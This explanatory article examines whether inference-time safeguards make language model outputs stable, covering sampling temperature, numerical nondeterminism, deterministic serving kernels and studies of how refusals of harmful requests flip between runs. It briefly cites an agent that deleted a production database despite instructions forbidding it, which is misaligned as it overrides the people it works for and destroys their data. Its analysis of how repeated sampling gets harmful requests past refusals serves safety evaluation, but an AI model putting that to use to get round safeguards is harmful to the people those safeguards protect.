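# Whether inference-time safeguards can stabilise language model outputs

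## How a response is produced and what it means for it to be stable

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. Chat assistants, coding tools and software agents run on such models. The same request to the same model can produce different wording, a different answer to a calculation, or a refusal on one run and help on the next. Developers therefore add inference-time safeguards. Inference means running a trained model to produce a response, and an inference-time safeguard is any mechanism that checks, alters, selects or stops the output while the model is producing it or before the output takes effect. Whether these safeguards can make outputs stable depends on where in the process the variation arises and on what "stable" means.

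### From a request to a text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. Given "So long and thanks for", its example network returns a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, but in one of the textbook's examples, a 12-word German title breaks into 27 tokens.

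The software joins the user's question to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and any earlier conversation. It then splits this text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through its layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a decoding rule uses them to pick one token. The software appends that token to the input and runs the network again, repeating the process until the decoding rule picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

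The step that matters most for stability is the return of each token to the input. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model continues "The dog chased" with "cat" (probability 0.659), "ball" (0.242) or "car" (0.099). If the model draws "ball", every later probability depends on that word, and the basic loop has no step for removing it. One different draw early on can therefore make two responses diverge permanently.

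How often the less likely token wins depends on a setting called temperature, written T. Softmax with temperature gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model faces a borderline request, and only two tokens can open its reply: "Sorry", with a logit of 2, and "Sure", with a logit of 1. At temperature 1 the two exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so "Sorry" has a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. At temperature 0.5 the division doubles both logits, to 4 and 2, and the probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.88. At 0.1 the scaled logits are 20 and 10, and "Sorry" is above 0.999; "Sure" turns up about once in 22,000 draws. Raising the temperature works the other way, and at 2 "Sorry" falls to 0.62.

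A response contains many such choices, and the chance of picking a less likely token at least once grows with each one. If 20 tokens in a row each had a gap of one between the two leading logits, the model would pick the most likely token all 20 times in about 0.2% of runs at temperature 1, 8% at temperature 0.5 and 99.9% at temperature 0.1.

The formula is undefined at zero, so "temperature zero" by convention means greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. In theory, greedy decoding gives the same text every time, but small numerical differences on real hardware can change the output. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* describes greedy text as generic and often repetitive. Sampling from the full distribution instead produces strange sentences, because each odd token is improbable but there are so many that one is drawn fairly often. Most systems compromise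 by using a moderate temperature or a rule that discards the least likely tokens before sampling.

Some models do not let developers set the temperature, so greedy decoding is not available as a safeguard. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports a temperature setting and ignores any value a developer sends. According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a model in that family accepts only the default temperature of 1.

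The generation loop runs a trained model without changing it. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into four stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict tokens across enormous collections of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests with suitable responses. Preference alignment shows it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen kind more probable. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. All four stages adjust the network's weights, which are fixed once training ends. A prompt changes only the context and the activations, so the model always turns the same context into the same probabilities. Because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, training a model to refuse makes "Sure" less likely but not impossible.

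### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can act at each stage of producing a response. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) maps existing methods onto these stages, from the assembly of the prompt to the loop in which an agent uses tools. Splitting the paper's output checks into checks on unfinished text and checks on finished text gives six points at which a safeguard can act.

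| Point of action | What the safeguard has to work with | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The user's text, retrieved documents, standing instructions | Refuse, rewrite, add instructions |
| The activations | The network's internal numbers at each step | Classify them with a probe, or change them to shift behaviour |
| The token probabilities | Logits just before the choice of a token | Forbid a token, or make it more or less likely |
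| The partial response | The text so far | Stop, or back up and try again |
| The finished response | The whole text, before delivery | Block, redact, regenerate, or pick one of several candidates |
| An action | A command, payment or file change that an agent proposes | Deny it, or hold it for approval |

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Activation steering means changing activations to change behaviour. A monitor is a classifier or model that scores a request or a response and can trigger a block, a closer check or a review. Monitors are in everyday use. For example, OpenAI lists "misalignment monitoring" among the strengthened safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra.

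Anyone who can send requests to a model can filter its inputs and outputs, but reading or steering activations requires the weights. Bai and colleagues also count pruning (removing parts of a network) and unlearning (removing things it has learned) as inference-time control. Both usually alter the weights, so they are closer to a last round of training than to a safeguard that acts on a response in progress.

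Filtering the request means predicting what the model would write. Filtering the finished response avoids this, but the user must either wait for the check or read the text before the check finishes. For agents, the last row of the table matters most, because an action may be impossible to undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

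The rows also differ in kind. Steering activations or reweighting tokens changes the distribution the text is sampled from, while checking a finished response leaves the model's distribution alone and removes some of the responses it produces. Both can lower the number of bad responses, but they affect variation differently, and describing that difference requires more precise terms than "stable" and "unstable".

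### Three senses of stability

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, separate three goals that discussions of "deterministic" models tend to run together.

Bitwise determinism means that the same request gives exactly the same output on every run. Engineers need this when they trace a fault or replay a session for an audit. Determinism requires a decoding rule without randomness, arithmetic in a fixed order, and unchanged hardware and software.

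Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different outcomes over many runs stay the same, even if individual outputs differ. For example, a model that refuses a certain request in 80% of runs on one server would also refuse it in 80% of runs on another, or after a software update.

Semantic stability means that the meaning or decision stays the same even if the wording differs. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "That would be Canberra" count as the same answer. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) calls this repeatability when the same question is asked again and reproducibility when the question is reworded. It measures both by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. This similarity is only a proxy for agreement, because two dosage instructions that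 differ in a single digit may score as very similar and still lead to different treatment.

Joshi and colleagues present these as a scale from strictest to weakest, with semantic stability at the weak end. This is a fair description of the engineering, but meeting a stricter notion does not always mean meeting a weaker one. A model that refuses one request in exactly 80% of runs, on every machine and in every month, has perfect distributional reproducibility but poor semantic stability, because one user in five gets the opposite decision. Bitwise determinism guarantees the same meaning when the same request is repeated, but not when the user changes a word.

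Each sense also needs its own test. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) uses a similar division, with three tests: exact equality of tokens for replay, agreement within a stated interval for overall statistics, and a comparison of the same items under both conditions for task outcomes. These tests can give very different results. In one of Verma's experiments, three models answered grade-school mathematics problems under greedy decoding, once without prefix caching and once with it. Prefix caching is a serving technique that reuses stored computation when several prompts share an opening. Turning it on changed the text of 34% to 47% of the answers, depending on the model, but moved average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

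That is a large-scale failure by the bitwise test but almost no change by the statistical test. An item-by-item comparison shows changes that the average concealed. For Qwen3-8B, one of the models, about 1.5% of answers went from right to wrong and about 1.4% from wrong to right, so the two nearly cancelled out. These changes would matter a good deal to a user whose own answer was among them.

No kind of stability makes an answer correct. Verma calls an answer that is wrong under both conditions a "stable error". A model that gives the same false date for a treaty on every run passes the bitwise test. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. For example, suppose two agents each complete half of ten tasks on average. If one always completes the same five, its owner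 can learn not to use it for the others, but if the second has an even chance on every task, its owner can't rely on it for any of them.

A model's wording can also change while its decision stays the same, which is common when the decision is a refusal. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent harmful requests to small open models five times each under greedy decoding. Qwen 2.5 7B returned identical text all five times for only 17.6% of the prompts, but the label on its decision changed for only 9.2%.

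### Stability score and flip rate

Larsen's study also provides two measures of decision stability. Another language model acts as a judge and labels each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. A prompt's stability score is the share of its runs that receive the most common label. The flip rate of a set of prompts is the share of prompts whose label changes at least once across the runs.

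If a model refuses a prompt in 16 of 20 runs and complies in the other four, the prompt's stability score is 16/20, or 0.8. The prompt also counts as a flip because its label changed between runs. The flip rate is the share of prompts that flip, so it would be 100% if this were the only prompt tested and 1% if it were tested with 99 others that never change. Larsen calls a prompt unstable when its score is below 0.8, so this prompt is not classed as unstable even though it counts towards the flip rate.

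Rabanser and colleagues use a harsher formula for tasks that an agent either completes or fails. Consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 when every run has the same outcome and 0 when the runs split evenly. The measures compare as follows when applied to refusals, with every other run counted as compliance.

| Refusals in 20 runs | Stability score | Flip? | Consistency, (2p − 1)² |
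|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | No | 1.00 |
| 19 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.00 |

The flip rate grows with the number of runs, because more runs give a rare outcome more chances to appear. A prompt with a 1% chance of compliance on each run would show a flip in about 5% of tests with five runs and about 18% of tests with 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

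Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate of a frequency. If 16 of them are refusals, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate is about 58% to 92%. This makes distributional reproducibility hard to check in practice, since detecting a modest shift in the frequencies for a single prompt can take hundreds of runs.

Whether the same set of responses counts as stable also depends on how the judge labels them. One of Larsen's prompts, a request for a copyrighted passage, produced ten refusals, seven partial answers and three compliances, for a score of 0.5. Counting the partial answers as refusals raises the score to 0.85, while counting them as compliances leaves it at 0.5.

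The measures apply to a model with or without safeguards, and the results can be very different. If a monitor screens the finished responses to the prompt with 16 refusals and replaces all four compliant responses with refusals, the score rises to 1 and the prompt no longer counts as a flip, although the underlying model would still comply one time in five. If the monitor catches only three of the four, the score is 0.95 and the prompt still counts as a flip. A monitor that blocked every response to every prompt would also get a perfect score, but the system would be unusable. A high stability score is therefore not enough to recommend a safeguard without knowing which sense of stability it provides, how much computation it uses, and how many legitimate requests it blocks.

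## Numerical differences between runs and how to remove them

Greedy decoding makes no random choices, but its output can still vary between runs. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. On a busy server, that order changes with the number of requests in progress.

### Rounding and near-ties

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from the left, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The two orders give different answers, and both are slightly off from the true sum of 1,008.

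Longer sums can be added in more orders, so they have more possible results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different answers, all very close to zero.

A language model computes sums of thousands of terms in every layer, often in a 16-bit format called BF16. BF16 keeps the equivalent of two or three decimal digits, so neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. In the 32-bit format FP32, they are about 65,000 times closer together.

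Most rounding errors don't affect the text because the top token is much more likely than the others. They matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a model's answers to the same question on two differently configured systems. Where the answers split, the probabilities on one system were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". On the other, they were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so greedy decoding picked "have" instead.

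By the softmax formula, the percentages in the first run put "know" ahead by a gap of 0.125 between the two logits. Between 16 and 32, adjacent BF16 numbers are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the neighbouring value would be enough to erase the lead.

After such a split, the two texts usually keep differing. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling several at once. The two responses to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512. Once one token differed, though, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

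### Why the order of addition changes

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that divide each calculation among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that output varies because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. It quoted a version of this explanation from a preprint by Yuan and colleagues as an example of what most accounts get wrong.

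Some GPU operations add numbers in the order they arrive, but running a trained language model normally doesn't need them. Programmers can combine the cores' results in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. As a check, the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same answer each time.

Batching is the main cause of numerical differences between runs. To use the chip efficiently, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with traffic. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work in whichever way is fastest for that batch size.

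For example, suppose a kernel has to add up a row of 100 numbers for each request. If there are 500 rows, each core can add a whole row from beginning to end. If there are only a few rows, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each row into five pieces of 20, gives the pieces to different cores and then adds the five subtotals. Each method gives the same answer every time it runs, but the two methods round differently.

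A user's result therefore depends on how many other people are using the service. Their requests change only the order in which numbers are added, and their text does not enter the response. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but each user controls only one request in the set. The same problem arises on servers that use other kinds of chip.

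Like batch size, the way a server handles a prompt can vary. It may process a long prompt all at once or in chunks, and it may reuse stored results for an opening it has already processed. Either choice can change how the sums are grouped, which probably explains why prefix caching changed so many texts in Verma's experiment.

### How far the outputs move

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

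Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations are true. The first split breaks bitwise determinism but barely changes the meaning, and a reader of a short biography would hardly notice it. In a long calculation, however, an early change of wording can lead to a different method and a different answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on mathematics and programming problems. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding on 12 system configurations, which varied in GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

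The largest effect was on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, where the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations in BF16. A standard deviation that large across 12 results means that the best and worst configurations differed by at least six problems. The length of the model's answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For the two models that don't write long chains of working, the standard deviation of accuracy was below two points.

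AIME'24 exaggerates the effect because one problem is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems in MATH500, over 90% of the reasoning model's responses diverged somewhere, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. Averaging over repeated runs also shrinks the differences. With 64 answers sampled per AIME problem, the model's mean accuracy in BF16 varied by only 0.4 points across six configurations. Numerical differences can change which problems a model solves in a given run while leaving its long-run success rate almost the same.

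When a researcher compares two models on one greedy run each, the choice of hardware alone may account for a gap of several points on a small test.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

One remedy is to make the rounding errors smaller. When Yuan and colleagues switched from BF16 to FP32, the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 was the same across all 12 configurations, and only 2.2% of its MATH500 responses diverged. But FP32 doubled memory use and running time. The researchers' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. Neither method fixes the order of addition, so near-ties can still flip, although much less often.

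Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, they divide the work the same way for every batch, even when another way would be faster.

The attention layers, which combine information from earlier tokens, needed a different rule. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250, and the boundaries would move if the number of tokens or groups changed. The lab's kernel cuts after every 256 tokens, which gives three groups of 256 and one of 232. The boundaries stay in the same places however the server schedules the work.

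With these kernels, all 1,000 responses to the Feynman prompt were identical, but generation was slower. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short responses from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. With the default version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, this took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than the default.

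The lab put the performance loss on matrix multiplication alone at about 20%. The loss was 63% when Gond and colleagues ran the lab's kernels on their own GPU, because the standard kernels used hardware features that the lab's did not. The performance lost to determinism therefore depends on both the restriction itself and how much engineering has gone into the deterministic kernels.

Batch-invariant kernels also slow down requests that don't need them. In one test, SGLang, another popular serving program, produced 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic response, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

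LLM-42 avoids this by checking the output after generating it. The server first generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary, fast way, then runs the model over them again in a single pass. This pass always processes the same number of tokens, with dummy tokens filling any gap, so it adds numbers in the same order every time and its results are repeatable. The server sends the user only the tokens that the second pass confirms.

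Suppose the fast pass writes "in New York" and the checking pass would have written "Queens" after "in". The server keeps "in", replaces "New" with "Queens", discards "York" and continues from there. Small errors in the fast pass's stored intermediate results could affect later tokens, so the server also replaces those results with the checking pass's. Each check yields at least one new confirmed token, so the process can't get stuck.

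In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below the ordinary mode. Across eight offline workloads, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. With every request deterministic, LLM-42 regenerated at most 11% of its tokens and was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of the eight workloads. When requests arrived continuously, LLM-42 typically regenerated more than 6% of its tokens.

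These speed measurements all come from one 8-billion-parameter model. The prototype also pauses every request during a check, and it can't reuse stored results from earlier turns of a conversation. The lack of reuse is a serious drawback for chatbots and agents, which resend a growing history with each request.

### Checking the whole serving system

A fixed order within each kernel does not guarantee a repeatable response, because the kernels are only part of a server. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines determinism for the whole system. Given the same model, deployment, prompt and starting state of the random-number generator, every run must produce bit-for-bit identical logits at every position in the response. This definition covers random sampling as well as greedy decoding, because a random-number generator that starts from the same state makes the same draws.

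The researchers used it to test the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. They varied the batch, the size of the chunks in which the server read the prompt, and the reuse of stored results. They also compared logits computed while generating a response with logits computed while reading the same text as input. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma3-4B, every deterministic configuration of both programs failed some comparisons of each kind. vLLM's mode matched in none of the 90 cases with different chunk sizes.

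The test compares every bit of every logit, and most differences are too small to change the highest-scoring token, so a mismatch does not necessarily change the text. The failures still show that a "deterministic" setting may make results reproducible for one model but not for another.

Qin and colleagues built their own serving system, Vosti, to meet the definition. It chooses its kernels at startup and never changes them in response to traffic. It reuses stored results only when the preceding tokens match exactly. A machine-checked proof shows that scheduling and storage cannot affect a request's logits, provided the kernels behave as specified. A separate program checks that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else is in the batch. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 65,000.

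Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' ordinary modes. Its guarantee covers one GPU and a fixed configuration, and depends on the compiler and chip working correctly.

Even with batch-invariant kernels, results can differ between generations of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that makes them identical by using only a basic multiply-and-add operation whose rounding follows a common standard.

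### What a single fixed output hides

Joshi and colleagues argue that bitwise determinism is the wrong goal for most uses. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible responses, and greedy decoding shows only one of them. If that response is safe, a safety test records no risk, even if the model would often give a harmful response when sampled.

The argument rests on the same arithmetic that makes flip rates grow with the number of runs. If each sampled response has a probability q of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in k attempts is

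1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Even a small q therefore becomes a substantial risk over many attempts.

Their safety experiment compares the two ways of testing on requests for dangerous help from public collections such as HarmBench, including some wrapped in stories or role-play. Each model answers every prompt once under greedy decoding and then eight times with random sampling. With sampling, an attack counts as successful if any of the eight responses is harmful.

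| Model | Attacks that succeed in one greedy response | Attacks that succeed at least once in eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13% | 40% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% |

The greedy test does not detect 25 of the 28 percentage points of risk for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The researchers conclude that greedy testing is most misleading for the models that look safest.

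It is unclear how far these figures are measurements, because the caption of the results table includes the phrase "our simulations" and the numbers in a similar table on reasoning are described as "simulated values". The pattern is also less dramatic than the conclusion suggests. From Mistral-7B downwards, the gap between the two columns stays at 25 to 27 points, so the amount of hidden risk barely changes. Its share of the risk grows because the visible risk shrinks.

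The comparison also uses eight responses per prompt from the sampled model but only one from the greedy model. If all prompts were equally risky, LLaMA-3.1-8B's 32% chance of at least one harmful response in eight would mean a 4.7% chance for each response, below its greedy rate of 6%. If the risk were concentrated in fewer prompts, the average chance per response would be higher. The table therefore shows the danger of repeated attempts, but not whether a single sampled response is more dangerous than a greedy one.

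The formula does not depend on the experiment. It is a strong argument against certifying a model on one greedy response per prompt if users will receive sampled ones, but a much weaker argument against repeatable arithmetic. Under Vosti's definition, a tester can draw 1,000 random responses to a prompt, each from a different starting state, and later reproduce any of them exactly, so a deterministic test can still cover a range of possible responses. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept strict determinism for regression tests, which check that a software update has not broken anything, and for audits that must replay past behaviour.

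Determinism is most useful for replaying responses. An engineer investigating a harmful response can reproduce it, change one component and see whether the response changes. Without repeatable arithmetic, the harmful response may not reappear even if the change had no effect, so the engineer cannot tell whether the change fixed anything. Replaying a sampled response also requires a record of the random number generator's starting state.

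The benefit to someone using the model is less clear. If a service gives the same greedy response every time, an attacker who is refused gains nothing by sending the same request again, so the formula for repeated attempts no longer applies. But a request that succeeds once will succeed every time, for anyone who copies it.

Determinism also does not make the fixed response a good one. Qin and colleagues point out that a system whose logits were always zero would meet their definition perfectly. Bitwise determinism would reduce the flip rate in Larsen's greedy runs to zero because the model would make the same decision each time it received a given harmful prompt, but for some prompts that decision could be to comply.

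The guarantee also no longer holds if one word of the prompt changes, because the model computes new logits, and if two decisions were nearly tied, it may switch from one to the other. Two people who ask for the same thing in slightly different words can then get opposite decisions, and each will keep getting the same one if they repeat their own prompt.

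## Random sampling and decisions that change between runs

Most chat services choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so a decision can change between runs even when the arithmetic is repeatable. How often it changes depends on how much probability the trained model assigns to the less likely decision.

### Why training leaves some probability behind

Because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, training can only widen the gap between the logits of wanted and unwanted tokens. In the earlier example of "Sorry" and "Sure", the gap was 1 and "Sure" had a probability of 27% at temperature 1. A gap of 5 would reduce this to 0.7%, and a gap of 10 to 0.005%. A decoding rule that discards unlikely tokens can remove "Sure" altogether only if its probability falls below the cutoff.

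Training on example refusals also changes the model less as those refusals become more likely. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's next token. The gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − p, so it shrinks from 0.5 when p is 50% to 0.01 when p is 99%. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises only responses that the model produces during training, so it may never penalise a harmful response that comes up once in 100,000 attempts.

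In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. They found that many requests had elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%. Even requests that a model refused on most runs sometimes produced usable instructions.

Decisions change between runs mostly on borderline requests. If a model refuses a request with probability p, two runs give different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 2% when p is 0.99, 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. A borderline request resembles both requests the model learned to refuse and requests it learned to answer, so its p is more likely to be near 0.5.

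Rounding errors produce the same pattern. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compared models with compressed copies that store their weights in 8 or 4 bits. For one model, between 86% and 100% of the changed decisions, depending on the compression method, were on the 16.3% of test questions where its top choice had a probability below 70%.

### Four small models and 876 harmful requests

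Larsen's study, first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measures this variation for refusals in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. It answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, using different seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generator) for the five runs. This gave 20 responses per request from each model, or 70,080 in all. The requests were direct, without jailbreak text, and the models had no system prompt.

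Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The table gives the flip rates.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 | All 20 runs | Share of responses that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
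| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate across five seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Qwen 3 8B refused far more often than the other models but had the highest overall flip rate, so a high refusal rate does not guarantee consistent refusals. Most flips were occasional exceptions. Only 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, had a stability score below 0.8.

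Within each model, prompts that drew more compliance were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Prompts with an obvious danger word such as "bomb" or "hack" were slightly more stable than the rest, and prompts of several sentences were slightly less stable.

Larsen also sorted the prompts into categories by keyword. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable:

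| Category | Prompts | Mean stability score | Prompts scoring below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

Larsen attributes this to the models lacking a clear standard for whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm, while training gives them clear guidance on self-harm. The ranking is consistent with variation being concentrated in borderline requests, but the exact figures are doubtful. The percentages imply 132 unstable prompts in the first three categories alone, but the study reports at most 125 for any single model. The category scores may therefore pool several models, in which case some of the apparent instability is disagreement between models.

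### How much of the variation comes from the judge

A flip can also occur because the judge labels similar responses differently. To check for this, Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses from two of the models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses. Because most responses are refusals, two judges that assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 71%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement above chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, was 0.62.

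The judges often disagreed about compliance, the most important label for safety. Of the 2,915 responses that Claude Haiku labelled as compliance, the Llama judge labelled 940 as refusals. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter may remove real variation along with errors, because judges are most likely to disagree about borderline responses.

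A judge can also give identical responses different labels. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical greedy responses to each of 154 prompts, and Claude Haiku gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81. For Llama 3.1 8B, only one of 643 identical sets received mixed labels.

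Claude Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often AI judges reverse their own verdicts when repeating an evaluation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Human review can remove more false flips. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* tested whether batching changes refusals, and closer examination showed that only 17 of 63 apparent changes were genuine.

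Partial answers inflate the flip rate too, since a refusal with some general advice may count as a refusal on one run and a partial answer on the next. Across Larsen's four models, the average flip rate is 24.9% with three labels. It falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. The 11.4% figure is the most useful for safety because it is the share of prompts that got full compliance on some runs but not others. That is about one direct harmful request in nine for small models, though the figure still includes judge errors.

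### Evidence from larger models

The largest model Larsen tested has 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear from that study whether larger models are more consistent. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four larger models 300 requests on sensitive topics, each in three wordings. GPT-5.2 refused some wordings and answered others for 75 of the 300 requests. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for between 32 and 38 requests, and Llama 3.1 405B for 18.

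These figures reflect both wording and random sampling, so they are not comparable with Larsen's. Gondil also concluded that real ambiguity is rare, because almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with three responses to a request, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the design mostly explains why so few requests fell in that range.

Developers sometimes include repeated runs in their reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test of 61 malicious coding requests. Anthropic ran each request ten times without the extra safeguards it uses in deployment, and the model refused in 90.3% of runs.

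Very different patterns could produce that average. The model might have complied every time with six of the requests and never with the other 55, for a flip rate of zero. Or it might have had the same 9.7% chance of complying with each request, in which case about 39 of the 61 would have flipped within ten runs. Repeating a request would help an attacker a great deal in the second case but not at all in the first. The system card gives only the average, although ten runs per request are enough to tell the two cases apart.

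In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested GPT-4o and three open models on about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, running each prompt first three times and then up to 100 times. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer test.

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. At temperature zero, 7.8% of responses from the open model GPT-OSS-20B were failures under Broadwater's broad definition, but most of those were gibberish. Only 1.3% of its responses were harmful, compared with 5.4% for Gemma 3N E4B, a much smaller model.

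### Small probabilities over many runs

Suppose a prompt has a 2% chance of producing a harmful response on each run. Someone who sends it once will probably see a refusal, but the chance of at least one harmful response in 50 independent runs is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

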